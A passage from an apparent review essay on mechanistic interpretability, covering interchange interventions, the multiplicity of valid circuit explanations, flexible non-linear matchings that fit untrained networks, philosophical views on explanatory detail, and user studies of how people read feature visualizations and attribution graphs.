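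To compare a simple model with a network, researchers use interchange interventions, which are the same thing as patching except that they make the swap in both models:

1. Choose a variable in the simple model and the part of the network that is supposed to correspond to it.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the simple model on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
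4. Run the network on the base, but give the matching part the activations it has on the source.
5. Check whether the outputs agree.

The fraction of base–source pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Here is a simple model of the small network. It has one middle variable, S = a + b, and its output is 1 if S = 1 and 0 otherwise. The natural match for S is h1, since h1 equals a + b on every input. Replacing S with its value from the source gives the simple model the source's output whatever the base is: 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four sources. The network gives h1(source) − 2 × h2(base):

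| | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, any base | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network, base (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Network, base (1, 1) | **−2** | **−1** | **−1** | 0 |

The bold numbers are wrong. Each of the three bases in the middle row agrees with the simple model on three sources, and the base (1, 1) agrees on one, so the total is 10 of 16. The match fails even though h1 and S have identical values on every input, because h2 also depends on the count. When only h1 changes, h2 keeps the old count and subtracts the wrong amount.

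If S corresponds to h1 and h2 together, both units take their values from the source. The network's output is then h1(source) − 2 × h2(source), the same as its output on the source, so all 16 pairs agree. The diagram with a single box for "how many inputs are on" is true of the network, provided the box stands for both units.

Neither set of grouping rules above would produce this box. On (1, 1), h1 and h2 have the same inputs but opposite effects on y. Ameisen and colleagues prefer boxes whose members affect the output in the same direction, and *ADAG* gives a pair with opposite effects a similarity of zero. Both sets of rules make sense for steering, since the effects of a mixed group would partly cancel. But they can also split up a variable that the network spreads over units with opposite signs.

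However, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Since y depends only on h1 and h2, replacing both amounts to replacing the whole run. Any simple model with one middle variable and the right outputs would pass, including one whose variable is "the inputs differ". Interchange interventions are a stricter test when the simple model has several variables and the researcher changes only some of them.

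### Several simple models for one network

Another model of the small network has two middle variables, "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on". The output is 1 if the first is true and the second is false. The first variable is matched to h1 and the second to h2.

For this model we have to decide how closely the outputs must agree. Most published tests compare only the model's choice of answer, so count y as "yes" if it is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Now take "at least one" from (1, 1) and "both" from (0, 0). The simple model answers yes, and the network gives 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, which is also a yes. With the values the other way round, the simple model answers no and the network gives 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, also a no. The two agree on every possible combination. So does the counting model, as long as S corresponds to both units. (With h1 alone it gets 11 of 16 under this looser rule.)

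The network therefore passes both as a counter and as a pair of yes-or-no checks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common this is. They treat two explanations as incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

They trained a small network, with two middle layers of three units each, to compute XOR. They then searched it exhaustively for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

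The problem was worse in larger networks. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

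Some of these disagreements may be shallow. In the small network, h3 has three lines, and including or omitting any of them makes no difference to y, so counting each combination separately gives eight perfect circuits that all explain y in the same way. The two simple models above are also compatible. The count S is the number of true statements among "at least one is on" and "both are on", so the counting model is a coarser version of the other.

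This can't account for everything Méloux and colleagues found, because they ignored simple relabelling and, when searching for matches, counted only minimal ones. A better reason for hope is that their networks had a very simple task, and a unit that has to behave sensibly on only four combinations of inputs can be interpreted in many ways. When the networks had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to about four functions. Language models have far more varied tasks, which should rule out many interpretations, but they also have far more parts in which to find new ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who claims this needs to show why.

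Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same model. On a pragmatic view, any of them is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This view is less satisfying to someone who wants to know how the model actually reached its answer. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since competing explanations often differ by a single node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, giving a causal reason for any part it leaves out.

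If a published figure passes a test, that supports the claim that the model can be described this way better than the claim that the model works this way. The second claim needs evidence against particular rival diagrams, such as the result of an intervention for which the two diagrams predict different outcomes.

### Matchings that can fit anything

There is a deeper problem with the matching. Researchers usually have a computer search for a direction in the activations that matches a variable, rather than matching the variable to whole units. This matching is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the matching can be any reversible transformation of a layer's activations.

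They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then passes as an abstraction of almost any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match to the algorithm's variables.
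- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The false diagram y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), with its "only *a*" and "only *b*" units, shows how this works. It failed earlier because removing h3 doesn't change y, but with a flexible matching it passes. All we need is a table that translates the state of the three units into "only *a*", "only *b*" and a spare variable, and back again:

| Only *a* | Only *b* | Spare | h1, h2, h3 | y | Where the state comes from |
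|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | input (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | input (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | input (0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | input (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | invented |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 1 | invented |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 1 | invented |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 2 | invented |

To swap "only *a*", we run the network on the base, look up its state in the table, change the entry in the first column to its value on the source, and set the units to the values in the row with the new combination. For example, on the base (1, 1) with the source (1, 0), the combination changes from 0, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 1. We then set the units to 3, 1 and 0, and y becomes 3 − 2 = 1, as the false diagram predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, because we filled in the invented rows with whatever states produce it.

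The diagram matches the network only because the table's states were chosen according to what the network does with each one. The table also relies on h3, which has no effect on y, because h3 is the only unit that distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1). And it puts the network into states that no input produces, such as h1 = 3.

The theorem shows only that such a matching exists. It might be impossible to find from a limited number of examples, or useless on new ones, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. So they trained flexible matchings on real networks and measured their accuracy on examples held back from training.

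One task was to decide whether the questions "are the first two items equal?" and "are the last two items equal?" have the same answer. With linear matchings, accuracy was high in the early layers of a small network and fell in the third, which seems to show where the network does each step. With flexible matchings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and even an untrained network with random weights reached over 80%.

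On the names task, a flexible matching also mapped a simple algorithm onto randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with perfect accuracy. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The largest begins to learn it around training step 3,000, but the most flexible matching was close to perfect from the start of training.

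This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. It also weakens the reply about overfitting, since these matchings worked on new examples. But an algorithm that copies the first item before comparing it scored about 50% on the equality task, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to matchings that were still not flexible enough.

One easy solution is to allow only linear matchings. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did and came close to perfect only at the end of training, which is what we would expect from a test that detects something the model has learned. But restricting the test to linear matchings assumes that networks store the relevant information along straight directions, and there is good evidence that they don't always do so. A linear test will miss a variable stored along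 a curve, while a flexible test may find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between these extremes. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes and didn't settle it.

A control helps even without a theory. As with heatmaps and feature labels, researchers can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and report both scores. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score comes from the matching procedure rather than from anything the network learned.

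Figures drawn from attribution graphs are less prone to this problem, because training fixes each feature's direction before anyone draws the figure. But people still choose how to group the features. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and people who group them by hand do so after seeing the graph. Testing the groups on new prompts would show whether they fit only the original example.

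### How much detail an explanation needs

A figure that passes all these tests still omits most of the model, and philosophers of science disagree about whether that is a defect.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that a mechanistic explanation gets better as it includes more of the relevant details. They judge relevance against a contrast, so a detail is relevant if it bears on why one thing happened instead of another. On this view, the acronym graph with 137 nodes is better than the one with 55 if the other 82 nodes help to explain why the model wrote this completion instead of another. The ranking by influence can't establish that, because it doesn't take a contrast into account. The missing "this is a maths problem" features probably don't help to explain why the model answered 95 instead of 94, so a figure about that contrast can omit them without loss. But they may be the most important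 part of explaining why it answered with a number at all.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel think that when a mechanism's behaviour depends on how its parts are connected and hardly at all on what they are, a diagram that leaves out the parts' individual properties makes the organisation visible. This is a good defence of supernodes. In the addition figure, suppressing the last digit and suppressing the size have separate effects because the two paths run side by side and meet at the end, and the exact features on each path don't matter to that explanation. But the defence depends on the diagram getting the organisation right. If merging features hides a loop, as the cross-layer transcoder may do with Copenhagen and Denmark, the diagram loses the organisation it was supposed to show.

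Michael Strevens's procedure for deciding what to omit starts with a causal model from which the outcome follows, then removes or blurs details for as long as the outcome still follows. The remaining details are the ones that made the difference, and adding the rest back would make the explanation worse. In the small network, h3 can be removed, but h2 must stay on (1, 1) because without it the model implies that y is 2. The pruning algorithm, by contrast, removes nodes until a fixed share of influence is gone, whether or not the answer still follows from the remainder. A hand-picked figure is even further from Strevens's standard, since its makers knowingly leave out necessary parts.

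Strevens's position is the easiest of these to test experimentally, because it amounts to applying the sufficiency test for circuits to the components in the figure. A figure that fails this test may still show some of the causes correctly, but its caption should not present it as the explanation of the model's answer.

All three positions are about leaving things out. An idealization goes further and deliberately includes something false, like a frictionless surface in physics. Attribution graphs contain several idealizations. They replace the MLP layers with a transcoder, hold attention fixed, and present groups of slightly different features as one.

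Will Fleisher defends the use of simplified models to explain AI systems. Critics object that an explanation based on a separate, simpler system is only a rationalization, because that system works differently from the one it is supposed to explain. Fleisher replies that scientific models routinely misrepresent their subjects and still give real understanding. So it is not enough to object that a transcoder is not an MLP layer. Emily Sullivan agrees that an explanation can contain falsehoods and still be good, but she argues that each distortion needs evaluating, because some explanations of AI systems idealize successfully and others are deceptive. She concludes that leading methods for scoring the importance of inputs do not currently idealize successfully.

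Whether a distortion is acceptable depends on the question the diagram is meant to answer. Holding attention fixed barely distorts an account of how Claude gets from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". In the Aunt Sally example, the same simplification is misleading because it removes what the reader wants explained, even though both figures state it in the same words.

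## What viewers can correctly infer from a visualization

A diagram can be true of a model and still leave readers with false beliefs about it, so researchers have to test what readers infer. Asking people whether a picture is clear or convincing is the easiest test, but it doesn't reveal much. Most people would probably call the brightness picture of the small network clear, but they would have to guess whether switching off h1 or h3 would change y.

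The question about switching units off is a better test of causal understanding because, on the interventionist account, a causal claim is a prediction about what an intervention would do. Researchers can also check the answer by running the network with those units off. Viewers may still predict correctly without understanding the cause, through luck, common sense or a rule of thumb, so the test needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without the picture.

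### Predicting which patch matters

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether seeing a unit's optimised images helps people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's activation. Defenders of optimised images had argued that they separate causes from correlates. If they do, people who have seen them should predict these changes well.

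The units were channels of InceptionV1. For each unit, the researchers made two copies of a photograph that activates it strongly and hid part of each copy with a square patch. They placed the patch where it left the unit least active in one copy and most active in the other. Participants saw both copies next to nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the references all seem to show dogs' eyes, for example, the sensible choice is the copy that still shows the dog's eyes. The instructions described images that a machine "favours", so participants didn't need to know what an activation is.

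Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different references:

- optimised images
- top examples, which were photographs
- a mixture of five top examples and four optimised images
- top examples with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references at all

Each person answered 18 test questions and three easy ones that checked their attention. The two lead researchers also answered every question, as experts. Together, the 323 online participants and the two experts completed more than 12,000 trials. The main results come from 7,350 of these trials, after the researchers excluded anyone who failed a quality check.

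| References | Online participants | Experts | Online participants' time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Top examples | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For online participants shown optimised images, the paper's abstract gives 68% and its results figure gives 67%, a small difference given margins of error of 3 to 5 percentage points. Online participants did significantly better with every kind of reference than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another.

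The other results should be compared with the 60% in the last row, which people scored without knowing anything about the unit. They did better than chance because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would be correct 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied area. Always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less eye-catching area would be correct 61% of the time.

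A rough calculation shows how much the references added. Suppose they reveal the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions, and on the rest people do as well as they would without references. Then

k + (1 − k) × 0.60 = 0.67

so *k* is about 0.18, or roughly one question in six. With 0.50 in place of 0.60, *k* would be 0.34. Anyone who compared the score with pure guessing would therefore credit the pictures with almost twice as much.

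Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, since the experts, who had designed the task, did only slightly better. But the task may have been too coarse. A patch of fixed size often can't hide a dog's eye without hiding much of its face, so a viewer who has correctly learned that the unit responds to eyes and not faces may gain nothing from knowing it. Accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most units and high for a few, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black. Even so, optimised images had no advantage over photographs on a test where they should have had one.

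The researchers also measured how often pairs of participants made the same choices, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.33 among people who saw top examples, 0.28 among those who saw no references and 0.14 among those who saw optimised images, so the optimised images seem to have led different viewers to different conclusions. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar.

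Like the images themselves, the experiment covers only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the network's answer.

### Recognising a unit's favourite photographs

An earlier experiment by much of the same team used an easier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants chose which of two different photographs activates a unit strongly. One photograph came from near the top of the unit's activation range and the other from near the bottom. For reference, participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible.

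In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with optimised images. Without references they were close to chance. When they chose correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images, and more often very confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures for the same arrangement of references were 91% and 72%. Experts did no better than lay people. Units chosen for their clear optimised images were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some evidence that the published examples are not wildly unrepresentative.

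These scores are much higher than the 67% in the occlusion experiment, but viewers didn't have to predict the effect of an intervention to get them. They could match the overall look of the pictures without knowing which part excites the unit. The occlusion questions depend on that knowledge, which is probably one reason photographs had no advantage in that experiment.

Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitive they found the optimised images. The answers varied greatly and were neutral on average, although the images had clearly helped. A few participants found them exhausting to understand. The researchers were often surprised by participants' correct choices and couldn't explain them. So people can extract information from a picture that they don't find clear, and ratings of clarity alone would not have shown this.

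*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to test whether units in larger and more modern networks are easier to understand. There was reason to hope so, because a larger network has more units to spread its concepts over, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The study had more than 1,900 participants and covered 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million.

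With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were harder. Optimised images helped less than photographs for every network. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes, but photographs still helped far more.

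Even the 80% overstates what people had learned. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the references the same but asked about less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation range instead of the very top, and it was close to chance when the references were optimised images. Units that were easy with extreme photographs did not reliably stay easy. Accuracy could also have dropped because the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason. The researchers found no sign of a separate group of strong activations, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since two causes can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

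*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 study of newer vision models, raises a problem with the easy version too. In one trial that the study reproduces, corn appears among the references that barely activate the unit and in one of the two photographs to choose between. A viewer can rule out that photograph and pick the other without knowing what the unit detects. To measure this, the study repeats the task but replaces the strongly activating references with uninformative images. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should fall to 50%. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The occlusion experiment is less vulnerable to this shortcut because it showed only strongly activating references and made both options from the same photograph.

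### Language-model features and circuit graphs

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly seven thousand units in InceptionV1 with human participants would cost about $25,000. A modern transcoder can have millions of features, so cost is one reason there are few comparable experiments on language models.

In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated how interpretable the features of three kinds of sparse autoencoder were. The raters saw examples from each feature's whole range of activation, which is better than showing only the strongest, and didn't know which autoencoder a feature came from. They rated the three kinds about equally. Such ratings are useful for comparing autoencoders, but a high rating means only that the rater thought they saw a pattern, because the raters didn't have to predict when a feature would be active or what would happen if someone removed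 it.

Other work has replaced the human judges. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into supernodes using the features' descriptions. According to automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those people made. On questions about capitals that need an intermediate step, the model produced a group for that step on 97 of 100 prompts. The result suggests that a machine can do much of the work of drawing a simplified graph, but it doesn't establish whether people understand the graph. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even after researchers have found and verified a circuit, they still have much work to do to make it legible.

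Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, did test readers of circuit graphs. ELIA is a web tool for looking inside OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It has three pages:

- heatmaps of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output
- plots that use PCA to place the prompt among different types of task
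- circuit graphs made with a small cross-layer transcoder

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks at each picture along with a summary of the underlying data and writes an explanation in ordinary language.

The participants were 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. Each used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the generated explanations helped close the gap between novices and more experienced users.

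The novices' scores are encouraging but weak evidence for this conclusion. The study reports no group that used ELIA without the generated text, so the text's effect is unknown. The questions may also have been easy. A score of 95% on nine questions means about one mistake for every two novices, so more experienced participants could hardly have scored higher. Participants also frequently relied on the person running the session for context, which may have raised their scores.

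The non-significant correlation doesn't show that experience made no difference. With 18 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant at the usual level. The estimate of 0.30 suggests that experienced users do better, but its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

Students' opinions of the pages varied more than their scores. They gave the clarity of the PCA plot a median rating of 5 out of 5, and the heatmap's ease of use a 3, the lowest in the study. In interviews, students called the main circuit graph overwhelming, but they liked a tool that isolates the connections of one feature. These opinions are a good guide to what people will want to use, but they don't show that students understood the limits of what they saw, such as how much of the original data a PCA plot discards.

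Eidt and Feldhus also report "faithfulness" scores for the generated text. For the circuit graph overview, 45 of 46 statements passed, as did 59 of 68 for plain gradient heatmaps. But these scores compare the text with the data behind the picture, not with what OLMo-2 does under intervention, so they are closer to display accuracy than to faithfulness. A program checks the numbers, and Qwen, which also wrote the text, judges the vaguer statements under fixed rules. Qwen accepted the statement that high activations in the last layers "suggest a strong confidence in the model's output" based on the general assumption that late layers bring information together, not on a measurement of OLMo-2's confidence.

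Eidt and Feldhus also ablated features and paths from their graphs and found that this changed the model's output probabilities much more than ablating random ones did. This supports the graphs' accuracy, but the comprehension scores don't measure whether a student could have used a graph to predict any of those changes.

### How the form of a chart affects causal conclusions

People also bring habits from ordinary charts. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) showed 136 people the same artificial data as a bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot and a written description. The data always had a correlation of 0.6, and the labels came from one of four topics. One topic paired how often students eat breakfast with their grades.

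Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a causal statement, such as that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often. This is a prediction about an intervention, and the data can't support it, since well-organised students might both eat breakfast and study more. Participants still tended to agree, with average ratings of 77 for bar charts, 71 for text, 68 for line graphs and 67 for scatter plots. When they described the data in their own words, they drew causal conclusions 39% of the time from text, 34% from bar charts, 21% from scatter plots and 18% from line graphs. Chart type had little effect on how strongly they agreed that the two things were correlated.

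The bar chart had only two bars, one for each half of the data, and the text made the same comparison. To test whether the grouping or the bars mattered, the researchers ran a second experiment with 129 people, using letters instead of topics. Average agreement with the causal statement was 85 when the data was divided into two groups, 83 with eight groups and 64 with sixteen. With grouping held constant, bars got slightly lower ratings than lines or dots. Bars also got the lowest ratings in a third experiment, where the charts didn't group the data.

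Xiong and colleagues conclude that grouping is the main reason bar charts look causal, but its effect may not be specific to causation. Grouping hides the scatter in the data, which may simply make a relationship look stronger and every claim about it more believable. In their results, agreement that the variables were correlated fell from 92 to 70 as the number of groups rose, about as much as agreement with the causal statement did. Only the first experiment found a difference specific to causation.

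In that experiment, the topic had an effect about ten times as large as the chart's on a standard measure. People readily accept that smoking causes cancer, and mostly don't accept that using Internet Explorer causes murders, however the data look. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* finds that causal beliefs even influence which pattern people notice in an ambiguous scatter plot. When the pattern conflicts with their beliefs, people often explain it away by suggesting a hidden cause or biased data. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* measured what people believed both with and without a chart, to separate such beliefs from the effect of the picture. The group with no references in the occlusion experiment served the same purpose.

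None of these experiments used pictures of neural networks, but their results probably apply fairly directly to bar charts and scatter plots of activations, which are ordinary statistical charts with unusual data. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) notes that people confused correlation with causation in every chart type that Xiong and colleagues tested, so changing the chart type is unlikely to fix the problem.

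It is less clear how much of this applies to circuit diagrams. An arrow in an attribution graph is supposed to represent a causal contribution, so readers are right to interpret it causally, but they may believe it too easily. If prior beliefs have as much influence here as they do with ordinary charts, a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" will be persuasive mainly because readers already know that Austin is in Texas. Supernodes might add to this by averaging over features that behave differently, much as a chart with two bars hides the scatter in a hundred data points. Both of these ideas are untested guesses.

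There seems to be no published experiment in which people use an attribution graph to predict the effect of an intervention, though one would be easy to design. Participants could see a prompt and a graph, then predict which of two supernodes would reduce the probability of the answer more if removed. One comparison group would see only the prompt, since people can use general knowledge to predict the effect of removing "Texas". Another would see the same boxes with the arrows shuffled, to test whether participants use the arrows as well as the labels. The most informative questions would be ones where common sense gives the wrong answer, such as the effect of removing the neurons labelled "medication safety deflection", which made harmful answers disappear.
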